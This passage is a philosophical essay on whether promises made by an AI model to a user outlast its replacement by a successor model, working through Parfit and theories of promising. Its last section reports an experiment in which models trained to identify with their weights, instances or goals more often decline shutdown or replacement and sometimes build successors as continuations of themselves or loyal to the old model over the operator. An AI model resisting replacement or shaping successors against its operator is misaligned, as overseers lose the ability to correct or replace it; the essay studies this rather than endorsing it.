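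Parfit went further in the 1973 essay than in the book by allowing that weak connections might cancel a promise, whereas section 110 says they reduce its strength. But he was more cautious in the essay about how far a change of view about persons threatens promises. He suspected that it threatens them less than it threatens punishment, since promising is a conventional, or "artificial", practice, while in section 110 he treats the two alike.

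If promising is a convention, people can decide how far it extends. In his 1973 essay, for example, Parfit says that it perhaps makes sense to believe that people inherit their parents' commitments, and that if so, a later self could inherit commitments too. He adds that most people don't think their children are bound in this way. Still, an heir doesn't have to be the same person as the one who died, or even much like him. If people adopted such a convention for assistants, model B could owe Dana her reviews without being model A.

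### Promising on behalf of later selves

Parfit thinks that a change in the promisor's identity affects a promise differently from a change in the promisee's. The promisee can guard against changes in her own identity through the wording of the promise. Dana could get model A to promise to help her and all her later selves. If she then changed so much that the book meant something quite different to her, nobody could say that the promise was made to someone else. People can promise a friend that they will help her children, so they can also promise to help whoever she becomes.

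The promisor can't do the same so easily. If he says, "I, and all my later selves, shall help you," one can object that he binds only his present self. Parfit says this objection has some force because it resembles the everyday rule that people can bind only themselves.

Taken literally, the objection would rule out promising altogether, because if "my present self" meant the speaker at the moment of speaking, no promise would last until it fell due. The phrase has to mean the part of a life over which the connections stay strong. *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* (Anomaly 2008), a defence of Parfit, quotes his warning that talk of successive selves suits only cases with some sharp discontinuity. A person rarely goes through such a break in ten weeks, but Dana's assistant goes through one overnight if model B is newly trained.

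Suppose model A had told Dana, "I, and the models that replace me, will review one chapter a week." A person who said this about his later selves could answer the objection by saying that they are all him, in the ordinary sense, so he is binding only himself. Model A can't say this unless model B is the same model. Otherwise it is more like a retiring dentist who assures a patient that his successor will honour a discount. The patient may have good reason to believe him, and he may be at fault if the assurance turns out to be false. But the successor owes the discount only if she agreed to it or took over the practice on terms that include it. Model B could likewise take on the reviews by some act of its own, but model A can't do this for it. Dana can therefore use careful wording to protect the promise against changes in herself, but she needs a promisor that lasts longer than model A to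 protect it against a change of assistant.

Parfit's argument depends on the connections between earlier and later selves, so people can't escape a commitment just by claiming to be a new self. He imagines a man who says it was only his past self who robbed the bank this morning. Others can plausibly reply "It was you", and they may also know that he is being insincere. Companies have a similar temptation, since they choose when to call something a new model. A company might give a lightly adjusted model A a new name and announce that all earlier promises have lapsed, but the new name wouldn't weaken the connections between the two models.

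### What is left after each replacement

Dana's promise of secrecy has no end date, so it may have to survive several replacements. Some invented numbers show what happens to connectedness along the way. Say that 1,000 direct connections hold between model A in one week and model A in the next, so that strong connectedness requires 500. Model B keeps 60 per cent of model A's memories, traits and intentions, which makes 600 connections, and it has 400 new ones of its own. Later the company replaces B with model C, which keeps 60 per cent of what B had. If each loss is independent of the others, the share of model A that is left in model C is

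0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

or 360 connections. Model A is strongly connected to B, and B to C, so C is continuous with A. But 360 is below the threshold, so C is not strongly connected to A.

In Reid's human version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, an eighty-year-old general remembers capturing an enemy's standard as a forty-year-old officer. The officer remembered stealing apples as a boy of ten, but the general doesn't remember it.

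If each replacement keeps a share *r* of the connections, then *r*ᵏ is left after *k* replacements:

| Share kept each time | After one replacement | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| 60% | 60% | 36% | 22% |
| 40% | 40% | 16% | 6% |

If each replacement preserves 90 per cent of the psychological connections, the sixth successor is still strongly connected to model A, but the seventh isn't. If each preserves only 40 per cent, model B isn't strongly connected to model A, and so isn't continuous with it either.

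The result depends heavily on the assumption that losses are independent. If every round of training preserves the same 600 things, model C will have 600 connections with model A. If the losses fall entirely on what B got from A, C will have only 200. So if each model keeps 60 per cent of the one before, model C could keep anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent of model A. Companies try to keep an assistant's general character steady, so connections of character may well be near the upper end, but a single fact about one user's co-author could disappear at the first replacement.

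Parfit doesn't give a rule for turning connectedness into strength of obligation. If obligation is proportional to connectedness, model B is bound at 60 per cent and model C at 36. If only strong connectedness counts, B is fully bound and C not at all. If continuity is enough, both are fully bound. Parfit's 1973 comparison with relatives suggests a gradual decline, which is closest to the proportional rule, although nobody could measure connectedness that precisely.

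What would an obligation at 36 per cent be? Palmer raises this problem in *Parfit, the Reductionist View, and Moral Commitment*, a paper for the World Congress of Philosophy. If I promise not to tell a secret and then change, he asks, what could it mean that I am now obliged only to a certain degree not to tell? The same problem arises with Dana's drafts, since Model C can't keep 36 per cent of the promise by showing the co-author only part of chapter five.

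The strength of a promise is probably a matter of what can outweigh it. Suppose the co-author writes that Dana is in hospital and that the publisher will cancel the contract unless chapter five arrives tonight. A fully bound model might still refuse, while a weakly bound one might send the chapter. If the co-author is merely curious, both should refuse, because even a weak obligation outweighs curiosity. Palmer accepts that some commitments are stronger than others, so he can't object to degrees as such. He objects to a commitment growing weaker merely because the person who made it has changed.

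He has a good reason for objecting. People ask for promises because the other party may change. The promisee hardly needs the promise while the promisor is still as willing as when he made it. So if a promise had full force only while the promisor stayed the same, it would be weakest when the promisee needed it most.

Palmer illustrates this with a struggling artist who is about to throw himself off a bridge. A wealthy investor takes pity on him and offers to make his career, asking only that the artist help him if he is ever in need. Years later the artist is famous, and the investor, now living on the streets, asks him to keep his promise. Palmer thinks that Parfit's view would let the artist refuse, because both men have changed so much, and that this would be repugnant. It would be, but the story may not show that Parfit's view allows it, because a change in fortune isn't the same as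 a loss of connectedness. The artist presumably remembers the bridge and the promise, and he is still doing the same work. The change in the investor also doesn't matter if the promise was to help him and his later selves.

The argument about what promises are for doesn't depend on this story, and it fits Dana's situation closely. She wanted a promise in case the assistant later became less careful with her drafts, and a change of model is one of the most likely ways for that to happen. But the argument only establishes what a promise must survive to be useful to her, not that model A could make one that survives a change of model. A couple who book a violinist want music at their wedding whatever happens, but if she dies, no other violinist is obliged to play. Palmer concludes that persons must be the ones who hold commitments, however much they change. If a model takes the place of the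 person in this account, model A's promise should keep its full strength through any update that leaves it the same model, and end when model A does.

### Two successors

Companies can also replace one model with several. Suppose the company fine-tunes model A into a general assistant, B1, and an assistant for writers, B2. Dana's account includes both, and both can read her old conversation. Four reviews are outstanding.

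Parfit's view of such cases comes from his own imagined division, which works like that of Lefty and Righty. He can't be identical to both resulting people, since they are two and he is one, and it would be arbitrary to pick either. The best description, he thinks, is that neither is him. But he also thinks that this hardly matters, because his relation to each of them contains everything that ordinary survival contains. He writes the point as a formula:

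PI = R + U

For Parfit, personal identity requires that only one later person stand in the relevant relation to the original person. He argues that this uniqueness requirement can't add much value, because a second survivor doesn't alter the original person's relation to the first.

If only a model identical to model A can owe the reviews that A promised, then neither B1 nor B2 owes Dana anything. This is strange, because if the company had made only B1, a reductionist might have called it the same model as A and held it to the promise. Making B2 as well would release both, even though B1 itself would be the same. Any company could then cancel its assistants' promises by making an extra successor. Parfit says that people who think of dividing as dying confuse two with zero, and the conclusion that neither successor owes Dana anything seems to involve the same mistake.

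If Relation R is enough, B1 and B2 are both bound. The more sensible view is that they owe the four reviews jointly, so if B1 reviews chapter seven, B2 no longer has to. Two flatmates on one lease may similarly each be liable for the whole rent, although the landlord can collect it only once. If B1 and B2 each owed four reviews separately, Dana would be entitled to eight. But she accepted an offer of one review for each chapter, and it is hard to see why she should get more because of something the company did to its models.

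This doesn't work for secrecy. B1's silence doesn't help Dana if B2 sends her drafts to the co-author, so each of them has to keep the whole promise. Neither arrangement makes sense for some promises. Suppose model A had agreed to choose between two endings for the book if Dana couldn't decide, and she had agreed to accept its choice. If B1 chose one ending and B2 the other, she would still have two endings to choose between.

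These differences come from what model A promised and from how people usually handle shared debts. Relation R doesn't help to decide between them, because it holds equally between model A and each successor. Adams made a related objection to Parfit's formula. The existence of two survivors may be trivial when the question is whether dividing is as bad as dying, but not when the question is who has which rights and duties. Human practices assume that a person's past and future have at most one owner at a time. When a right or duty is difficult to divide, it matters a great deal that two claimants are equally well placed.

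Palmer instead imagines a duplicated promisee. He promises to look after a friend's money while she is in a teletransporter like Parfit's. The machine slightly damages her and creates an undamaged replica elsewhere, and both ask for the money. The replica is more closely connected than the damaged original to the woman who handed over the money, so Parfit's view seems to favour the replica. Parfit could answer that he wrote only about commitments becoming weaker, not about their passing to whoever is most closely connected. But if identity isn't what matters, he needs some other reason for excluding the replica. Palmer adds that if a promisee could be copied without limit, the promisor would have endless obligations.

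When the promisor is a model, people can copy it, and they already copy models on a large scale. The company may be running thousands of instances of model B, all with the same weights. If having those weights were enough to be bound by the promise, every instance would owe Dana a review of chapter seven, including those helping other people with their tax returns. On the joint reading this does no harm, since the first review fulfills the promise, but it would be odd to say that all the other instances had been under an obligation. If model A is still running for other customers, Dana can't reach it from her account.

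### Whether one agent lasts through the change

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard answers Parfit in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*. She grants, for the sake of argument, his view that there is no deep sense in which someone is the same person over time, but she thinks people still have practical reasons to regard themselves as one agent.

Korsgaard starts with a person at a single moment. If the halves of someone's brain disagreed about what to do and each sent its own orders to the limbs, the body would try to do two things and succeed at neither. The halves have to settle on one decision because they share one body. Projects have a similar effect over time. Someone who begins a career or a friendship is counting on a future self to continue it, and has to identify with that future self to be what they are now. She concludes that someone is a single continuing person because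 they have one life to lead, and not the other way round. Palmer says his own view of promises is close to this.

Model A and model B have no shared body that forces them to agree. The company can run both at once, so model A could review a stranger's novel while model B refuses to review Dana's. But Korsgaard doesn't think a body is essential, only that it is the basic unit of action given current technology. Thomas Nagel imagined a society in which everyone over thirty is replicated in new matter once a year, and Korsgaard would count each resulting series as one person because it could carry out plans and keep up relationships. She would not count a set of simultaneous copies as one person, since they would not necessarily lead a common life. By this test, a line of assistants that take over each other's users is more likely to be one agent than the many simultaneous instances of one model.

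That chance isn't very good, though. Nagel's replicas would wake up with last year's plans, whereas model B has model A's plans only if somebody passes them on. Korsgaard also thinks a person's identity can survive drastic changes she makes in herself, but not drastic changes imposed from outside. Engineers at the company decide what model B will be like, and model A normally has no say in it. So the line of assistants may meet her requirement of a common life but not her requirement that the changes be self-made.

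Korsgaard's account of groups carries over better. On her view, a group of citizens becomes a state when it adopts a way of settling conflicts, making decisions and planning for the future, and gives some of those decisions authority. The state is a single agent, although it has no deep identity either. A company could organise its assistants this way by keeping a record of their promises and setting a rule about who has the final decision on them. The same agent would then exist before and after model B replaced model A. But that agent would be the whole organisation, and model A would only have made promises on its behalf.

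Anomaly thinks Korsgaard's argument proves too little even about human beings. It shows that people need some unity for as long as their projects last. But a friendship may last a few months and a project a few weeks, so the argument doesn't show that a whole human life is the work of one agent. He adds that people can finish a project after changing a good deal. Dana's book needs an assistant for ten weeks, and a shared project is perhaps the best reason for treating A and B as one agent over that time. But projects can also continue after the people working on them leave. If an editor leaves halfway through a book, a colleague takes over, and nobody thinks the colleague must be the same editor.

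Korsgaard accuses Parfit of moving from facts about identity to conclusions about what people ought to do. Anomaly replies that Parfit begins with reasons people already have and uses the facts to adjust how far those reasons extend. This seems right, and the same approach applies to models. Technical details about how the company made model B can help to show whether a rule that promisors should keep their word covers model B, but they can't show that promises ought to be kept.

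Korsgaard's defence also relies on Kant's idea that people may legitimately see themselves either as objects to explain or as agents who decide. Anomaly objects that Picasso at seventy-five might then be the same person as Picasso at twenty-five from one point of view but not from the other. If both answers are true, truth is relative to a point of view. If the practical answer is only a useful belief, Parfit's description remains correct. Anomaly adds that practical reasoning depends on facts it doesn't produce. Someone choosing between two trains to Brooklyn needs to know where they go, and can't settle that by deciding. Similarly, model B can't make itself the promisor by deciding that it was.

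Anomaly also argues against the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who holds that people planning their future can't help thinking of their identity as all or nothing. Someone who has just learned that he has Alzheimer's disease may expect his distant future self to be only partly connected to him, and may plan accordingly. Model A would have been in a similar position if it had known its retirement date, and could have offered Dana six weeks of reviews and a note for its successor instead of ten weeks of reviews.

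Adams gives a different reason for thinking that promises keep their force as people change. People take out thirty-year mortgages and get married, and they care about their whole lives without caring less about the parts that will be less connected to the present. Adams uses an example from the philosopher Susan Wolf, in which parents discipline a small child for the sake of the adult the child will become, although the child and the adult will share few psychological connections. After discussing Parfit's case of a Russian nobleman, which is about who can cancel a promise, Adams doubts that reductionism has any implications for whether commitments bind.

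But Adams limits his claims to life as people know it. Ordinary changes don't affect his commitment to his own future, he writes, but a radical enough loss of connectedness might put a possible future outside it. If people often divided or merged, it might no longer make sense to treat pasts and futures as belonging to people the way we do now. He sees no reason to expect attitudes that are reasonable in ordinary life to be reasonable in such a world. Adams was thinking of science fiction, but companies do copy models, replace them all at once and run old and new ones side by side. His defence of human promises therefore doesn't tell Dana what to expect from model B.

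Palmer, like Adams, protects promises from Parfit's argument by tying them to a person who remains the same person while changing. This strengthens human promises over a lifetime, but it doesn't help Dana once model A is gone, unless model B is the same promisor. Parfit's view weakens promises within a life, but it also makes the boundary between individuals matter less. If promises bind because of connectedness, a model closely connected to model A could be bound to some degree without being model A. Among the critics, only Korsgaard offers Dana a comparable way for the promise to outlast model A, and it would bind an organisation rather than model B.

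## Why promises bind, and whom each theory would hold to them

Parfit and his critics mostly take it for granted that promises bind, and argue about how long the bond lasts. Philosophers of promising ask where the obligation comes from. Some trace it to the rules of a social practice, and others to an expectation the promisor raised, a right the promisor gave away or a resolution the promisor expressed. These philosophers were writing about people, so the conclusions about model B extend their theories and are not their own claims. This section covers the case in which model A's words to Dana were a promise, model A made it, and model B is a different, newly trained model.

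### The rules of a practice

David Hume thought promises exist only because people have a convention of making and keeping them. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he claims that people who knew nothing of society couldn't promise each other anything, even if they could read each other's thoughts. On his account, everyone gains from being able to rely on others, so the first reason to keep a promise is self-interest. Moral approval of promise-keeping comes later, partly through the influence of education and politicians.

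The American philosopher John Rawls gave the idea a more exact form in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His account has three parts:

- **The rule of promising.** Whoever says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances is to do X, unless certain excusing conditions hold.
- **The principle of fairness.** A person must do their part under an institution's rules if the institution is just and they have voluntarily accepted its benefits or used the opportunities it offers.
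- **The principle of fidelity.** "Bona fide promises are to be kept", where a bona fide promise is one that arises under the rule of promising when the practice is just.

Someone who breaks a promise is therefore taking a free ride on a practice that other people keep going.

As Rawls words it, the rule of promising covers only whoever says "I promise". But a practice could have a wider rule, such as the convention of inheriting commitments that Parfit considered. Rawls compared acts like promising to moves in baseball, where the rules let a substitute run from a base that a teammate reached, even though they are different people. A similar rule for assistants would transfer a retired model's outstanding promises to its replacement.

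Commercial conventions can alter obligations after two parties have made them. A lender can sell the right to collect a debt, and a bankruptcy court can cancel the debt. Lewinsohn argues in *By Convention Alone* that theories that don't appeal to conventions can't explain the moral effect of either. Dana needs a rule that changes who has the obligation, but selling a debt changes who can collect it, and bankruptcy ends it.

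Such a rule probably doesn't exist for models, since the contracts Facchini looked at don't even guarantee that the model will stay the same. A company could announce a rule and train its models to follow it. It could also announce that all promises lapse when it retires a model, but under Rawls's theory the practice must be just, and a practice that lets one side cancel its obligations whenever it likes probably isn't. Hume's conventions can form without an announcement. If users came to expect successors to keep their predecessors' word, and complained when they didn't, a rule could develop as it did for people.

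Even with a rule about successors in place, Rawls's principle of fairness may not apply to model B, because it covers only those who have voluntarily accepted the benefits of the practice. Model B does benefit, since Dana trusts it partly because model A kept its word for six weeks. But the company gave it her account without asking it, and the company profits from her trust. So on Rawls's version, the rule would most naturally bind the company. Hume's version doesn't require anyone to have accepted anything, but it does need an agent whom interest or moral feeling can move. Woods, in *The Normative Force of Promising*, holds that promise-breakers are liable to blame under the rules of the practice, and that people have a reason to keep promises because they want to avoid this blame. If model B doesn't mind Dana's blame, then on this view it has no reason to review chapter seven, whatever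 the rule is.

Scanlon objected that practice theories misidentify the victim of a broken promise. If breaking a promise is a kind of free-riding, the promisor wrongs everyone who upholds the practice, but most people think he mainly wrongs the promisee. *Promises Practices and Reciprocity* (2014) defends a practice theory against this objection. It argues that someone who breaks a promise treats the promisee as if she had no valid claim, although the rules give her one, and that this matters more when their relationship means more to them. On this view, model B could wrong Dana in particular, but only slightly, because they have only just met.

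### An assurance that somebody gave

Thomas Scanlon denies that promises depend on a practice. The philosopher Alida Liberman, in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, retells his example of two strangers from different societies on opposite sides of a river. Each one's hunting weapon has landed on the other's side, and they manage to promise an exchange without sharing any convention of promising. Scanlon explains the obligation by what he calls Principle F. Write *P* for the one who gives an assurance and *Q* for the one who receives it. *P* must do X, unless *Q* consents to its not being done or there is some special justification, if:

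1. *P* voluntarily and intentionally leads *Q* to expect that *P* will do X (unless *Q* consents to *P*'s not doing it);
2. *P* knows that *Q* wants to be assured of this;
3. *P* acts in order to give this assurance, and has good reason to believe that it has done so;
4. *Q* knows that *P* has these intentions and beliefs;
5. *P* intends *Q* to know this, and knows that *Q* does;
6. *Q* knows that *P* has this knowledge and intention.

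The same *P* appears in every clause, and in Dana's case *P* is model A. If model B has no record of the old conversation, it doesn't meet even the first condition. If it read the transcript and told her, "I'll carry on with the weekly reviews," it would meet all six, but it would be giving its own assurance, which doesn't mention secrecy.

The hard case is when model B has read the transcript but hasn't mentioned it. It knows that Dana expects a review on Monday and why. But it hasn't led her to expect anything, so at most it owes her what people normally owe someone who is about to act on a false belief. Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, illustrates such duties with a man who predicts, without promising, that he will join a demonstration. The organiser keeps a seat for him on the coach. He mustn't mislead her, his prediction should be reasonable, and if he changes his mind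 he should warn her in time to fill the seat, but he doesn't have to go. A warning from model B would similarly give Dana time to find another reader for her last four chapters.

A warning does much less to protect the secrecy of Dana's drafts, because she has already handed over six chapters. Owens allows that someone who made a careless prediction may have to make it come true if nothing else would prevent a serious loss. On that reasoning, whoever carelessly led Dana to think her drafts were safe, whether model A or the company, must now keep them private. The company could do so only by making sure that model B doesn't reveal them.

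One can object that Dana relied on "the assistant" rather than on model A, and may not have known that a model with a name and a retirement date was behind it. This helps to show that it was reasonable for her to expect the reviews to continue. But under Principle F, it also matters who led her to expect this. Like the patient whose retiring dentist assured him of a discount, Dana can have a reasonable expectation but a complaint only against whoever encouraged it.

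Scanlon's general moral theory may offer Dana more than his account of promising does. As Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023) quotes it, an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. One candidate principle is that anyone who knowingly takes over a predecessor's work must keep the predecessor's assurances or give fair notice. Without the option of giving notice, a human successor could reasonably reject the principle, since a stranger's assurances could take up her evenings. With that option, the principle looks hard to reject, and model B has no personal time to lose. Model B would then have a duty to Dana that doesn't depend on who made the promise, though the duty would be weaker than a promise because model B could meet it by giving notice.

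Another problem with resting Dana's claim on what she expected is that she might have expected less if she had known how soon companies tend to retire their models. On an expectation theory, her claim would then be weaker. Shiffrin (2007), in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, makes the general objection by altering one of Scanlon's cases. Harold gets his friend Hedda to promise not to tell his new colleagues about an embarrassing incident, but he is so anxious that he tells her he is almost sure she will break the promise. Shiffrin thinks the promise still binds Hedda. If so, a user who has lost three assistants and expects nothing from the fourth can still hold it to its own promises, though the case doesn't show that she can hold it to promises its predecessors made.

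### A right over the promisor's conduct

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz treats promising as a normative power, an ability to change people's duties by acts intended to change them. People have this power because it is valuable to them, since it lets them cooperate and depend on each other. Raz thinks a promise gives the promisor both a reason to do the promised act and an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on most of the considerations against doing it.

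On this view, if the co-author asks for chapter five because it would save him a phone call, model A should disregard his convenience altogether. Model B never exercised the power, so it has no reason to disregard his convenience. It may still refuse because sending the chapter would harm Dana, but it has to weigh that harm against the co-author's convenience each time he asks.

Owens instead thinks the power is valuable because a promise gives the promisee the authority that Hart described, which people often want for its own sake. Most theorists think people want promises because they want to know what others will do, but Owens replies that a prediction can supply that information without binding anyone. In one of his examples, you will enjoy a party only if I stay away, and I tell you that my doctor says I'll be in bed for two days with the side effects of a vaccine. This gives you more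 assurance than my saying that I intend to stay at home, but if the doctor is wrong I am free to go, though I should probably warn you.

So if the company told Dana that model B was 99 per cent likely to keep her drafts private, she would be well informed but would have no right to B's silence. On Owens's theory, model A couldn't have given her that right either. A promisor gives the promisee some of its authority over its own life, and can do so only by using that same authority. Owens adds that a promise to do something the promisor has no authority to do, such as killing someone, grants nothing. Model A had authority over at most its own conduct, so the theory gives a reason for Parfit's everyday rule that people can bind only themselves.

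Some rights do bind people who never agreed to them. If the owner of a house grants a neighbour a path across the garden, whoever buys the house usually has to allow it. As Owens notes, Grotius, Pufendorf and Locke all treated promising as a transfer of a moral power, much like a transfer of property. Perhaps model A gave Dana a right over the assistant's job, and model B took on the job with that right attached. But the homeowner could grant the path because they owned the garden. The job of being Dana's assistant belonged to the company, so only the company, or a model it had authorised, could attach such a condition to it. The comparison with property is also disputed. Owens (2024), in *Does a Promise Transfer a Right?*, argues that even an improved version of the transfer theory fails because of a difficulty that Hume raised.

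Seana Shiffrin thinks that a promisor transfers the right to act otherwise. She finds this no more mysterious than consent. A patient who agrees to an examination gives the doctor a permission he lacked before, just by expressing her will. The comparison also suggests a limit, because one patient's agreement doesn't allow the doctor to examine the next.

Shiffrin mainly argues that people couldn't have decent relationships without the power to promise. She imagines two friends, one of whom badly wants to move to a particular city, but only if the other comes too. The other is mildly in favour and has attractive alternatives. If they couldn't make promises, the first would have to hope, keep arguing, or offer favours to persuade the other, and any of these can strain a friendship. A promise from the other ends the discussion and gives the first friend, who is more vulnerable, a say in what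 happens.

Dana is certainly the more vulnerable party. Shiffrin's argument supports a power to make promises, so it shows at most that she should be able to get a promise from model B, even though, like Palmer's argument about what promises are for, it seems to favour a promise that outlasts a change of model. Dana can ask model B for a promise, but she has to know there is a new model.

Shiffrin gives a second reason why breaking a promise is wrong, and this one does apply to model B. She thinks it is wrong, other things being equal, to invite someone's trust and then act against the invitation. If model B writes, "Paste in chapter seven when you're ready," in the old conversation, it is itself inviting Dana's trust. She will naturally suppose that the terms agreed there still apply, and model B can read them. Sending chapter seven to her co-author would then betray trust that model B had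 asked for. Chapter five is less clear, since Dana handed it over at model A's invitation.

### A resolution made public

Liberman thinks that each of these theories leaves out some genuine promises. Con men can break promises without damaging their reputation, for example, and people make promises to friends who die before they can be kept, which leaves nobody to hold the right that Owens describes. She looks instead for something that every promise has in common, and finds it in the state of mind that a promise expresses. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

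1. Someone who promises to do X expresses a resolution to do X, on condition that the promisee accepts.
2. Such a resolution commits whoever has it, rationally and morally, to doing X, other things being equal.
3. Publicly expressing a state of mind commits the speaker to acting as that state requires, whether or not the speaker is really in it.
4. So a promise obliges the promisor to do X, other things being equal, even if the promisor never resolved to.

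A resolution here is an intention that the person means to keep in the face of temptation or a better offer. The resulting obligation is fairly weak. Liberman's example is a passenger on a delayed flight who promises the stranger in the next seat that he'll write a bad review of the airline. He ought to write it, but it's no great failing if he doesn't. Stronger obligations need something more, such as the harm that breaking the promise would do.

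The third premise would remove one obstacle to holding model A to its promise. Nobody can say whether a model truly resolves to do anything, but that may not matter, because on this theory an insincere promisor is bound too. (Liberman does require promisors to recognise that they are promising.) The premise also means that having an inner state like model A's isn't enough to bind model B. Even if model B had read the transcript, approved of the plan and resolved to follow it, it would owe Dana nothing on this account until it expressed the resolution to her. Nor can model B breach model A's resolution. The second premise depends on the idea that people undermine their own plans when they drop a resolution for no good reason, and someone who ignores another person's plan isn't being inconsistent.

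Liberman's defence of the third premise might seem to count against this. She argues that because people can't read minds, it is only fair that they should be able to take what others say at face value. Dana can't see which model is answering, either. The offer of weekly reviews is still on her screen in the first person, and the replies below it appear under the same name. It seems equally unfair to expect her to work out that "I" now refers to a different model.

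I think this shows less than it seems to, because the rule protects listeners from speakers who hide their state of mind, and here the speaker itself has changed.

But suppose a man takes over a colleague's mailbox and answers a customer without saying that he is new. The customer will reasonably take the colleague's earlier offers to be his. He ought to correct her, and if he writes "as I said last week", he has adopted the offers as his own. Similarly, model B has probably expressed the resolution for itself if it keeps writing in model A's voice and refers to "our reviews", but not if its first message tells Dana that it is a new model.

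### Whether the maker matters

Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace combine two of these theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They use the convention of promising to explain why there is an obligation, and the promisee's expectations to explain why breaking it wrongs her in particular. This combination fits Dana's case rather well. A rule about successors could put model B under the obligation, and Dana's disappointment would explain why a breach wrongs her in particular, even though a different model raised her hopes.

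She still needs the rule, however, and only a theory that bases promises on a social practice allows for one. For Hume and Rawls, the rules of the practice determine how much it matters who made a promise. For Scanlon, Raz, Owens, Shiffrin and Liberman, the link to the maker is part of what a promise is, so no rule could make model A's promise binding on model B, though model B can easily bind itself.

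If models can promise at all, model B is bound under all of these theories once it tells Dana in its first message that it will review a chapter a week and keep her drafts from her co-author, because it has then made its own promise. The theories' conclusions differ only if model B takes over without mentioning either commitment.

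## Whether shared character or passed-on memory carries a promise

On most theories of promising, model B is not bound until it makes a commitment of its own. Parfit's account of persons suggests another way B could be bound, because an obligation might follow the psychological connections between an earlier self and a later one. Two such connections could link model A to model B. The company may have trained the same character into both models, and it may have given B the record of A's conversation with Dana.

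### Alike as twins are alike

John Locke thought that people who have forgotten their crimes deserve no punishment for them, a view the philosopher Peter Geach called morally repugnant. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, agrees that forgetting a crime does not seem enough to rule out punishment, and thinks changes of character are more relevant. His example of a great change of character is a pleasure-seeking Italian youth who becomes St Francis. If a change like that can weaken a commitment, a character that stays the same should preserve it, and part of the character that model B shares with model A may be a disposition to keep promises.

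But that disposition concerns one's own promises. A reliable plumber finishes the jobs she took on, and nobody thinks less of her for not finishing the jobs that other reliable plumbers took on. Her reliability affects how she treats her commitments but doesn't determine which commitments are hers.

Suppose identical twin sisters have the same character and are equally good at keeping their word. One promises a neighbour to water his plants in August. The other would have made the same promise if he had asked her, but he didn't, so she has no obligation to water them.

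The twins are alike because the same parents and upbringing shaped them both, and neither got her character from the other. This matters in Parfit's account because a connection is a causal link, not just a resemblance. Keeling and Street take an example from the philosopher Eric Olson, in which a woman has forgotten her childhood fear of heights but still avoids ledges because of it. Her caution connects her to the child because the child's fear produced it. If she avoided ledges only because of a safety course at work, she might behave the same way, but her caution would not connect her to the child.

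One can test for a connection by imagining that the earlier party had been different. Suppose something had gone wrong in training and made model A indiscreet. If the company made model B by fine-tuning A's weights, B would probably have been indiscreet too, unless the engineers noticed and corrected it. If the company trained B from random weights towards the same written description of a good assistant, B would be just as discreet as it is now. A and B are then like twins, and their resemblance, however close, gives Dana no claim on B.

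Dana needed the promises because they were more specific than any trait of character. Conscientiousness alone would not lead a model to review one chapter a week. Dana might fairly say that she doesn't care where model B's discretion came from, as long as it is discreet, but a discreet assistant would normally share a draft with a co-author, which she had been promised would not happen.

### When the older model helps to train the newer one

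Companies can train a new model, B, on text that an older model, A, wrote. When the aim is to pass on A's abilities, engineers call this distillation. B's character then depends on A's. If A had been indiscreet, its answers would have been indiscreet, and B would have learned from them. Parfit thinks any cause can preserve psychological continuity, so on his view it shouldn't matter that a trait reached B through sample answers. Keeling and Street allow that a model and a smaller version distilled from it might be similar enough for psychological continuity, though they treat this as an open question.

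However, people also get their characters from one another. An apprentice may learn honesty from the carpenter who trained her, and if he had been less honest, she would have been too. But she is not bound to build the cupboard he promised a customer. So dependence on an earlier character can't be enough by itself to carry a promise. Parfit could answer that the apprentice took only a few traits from the carpenter, whereas the replica on Mars has all of the traveller's. A distilled model could fall anywhere between these two.

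What distillation leaves out is probably more important than how much it passes on. The sample answers would typically come from many conversations and teach B how A usually behaves, but they need not include anything about Dana. B could then have A's manner and values without remembering the promise or intending to keep it, and memory and intention seem to be the connections a promise depends on most. The company could add Dana's conversation to the training text, but that would expose the drafts A had promised to protect.

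Distillation also raises the earlier problem that a rival company's model could owe Dana reviews, because anyone who collects enough of A's answers can train a model on them.

Whether B's character descends from A's depends on how engineers made B, but that doesn't settle whether the descent matters. *A Structural Framework for Succession* calls whatever feature an arrangement treats as carrying forward from an original system to its successors the "identity characteristic", and deliberately doesn't specify what it is. It also distinguishes the descendants that a modification allows from those that somebody recognises as continuing the original. Trained character could be the identity characteristic in Dana's arrangement, but neither she nor the company ever chose it.

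### What a model counts as itself

If model B believed that it had made model A's promises, that belief wouldn't bind it, but would probably affect whether it kept them. In October 2026 *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* reported an experiment on what happens when training gives a model a particular idea of what "I" refers to. According to the paper, neither OpenAI's published specification for its models nor Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives a definite answer to what "I" refers to.

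The researchers started with five open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. They trained five versions of each model to identify as different things: its weights, a single running instance, a goal, a set of stable preferences, or its whole model family, including its successors. The training text for each identity consisted of 1,200 short exchanges of questions about identity, with answers that stated what the model was and when it would cease to exist. The researchers filtered out anything that expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgement, so they did not train the models to protect themselves.

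The models then faced hypothetical decisions. In one, an operator proposes to replace the model's weights with new ones that would do the job equally well and to delete every copy of the old ones. The model has to approve or decline. Parallel scenarios would instead end the running process, the model family, the goal or the preferences. In another, the model learns of a second deployment exactly like its own and has to decide whether that deployment is itself. In a third, the model is about to retire and has built its own successor, trained fresh within the same series. It can train the successor as its continuation, as an individual that puts the old model's instructions above the operator's, or as an individual that follows the operator.

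| What the model learned it was | Rejects ending that thing (change from untrained models, in percentage points) | Counts an exact copy as itself | Makes its successor a continuation of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | n/a | under 1% | 4% |
| Its weights | +45 | 70% | 11% |
| One instance | +52 | 0% | 10% |
| Its model family | +27 | 39% | 48% |
| Its goal | +8 | 80% | 44% |
| Its preferences | +24 | 83% | 43% |

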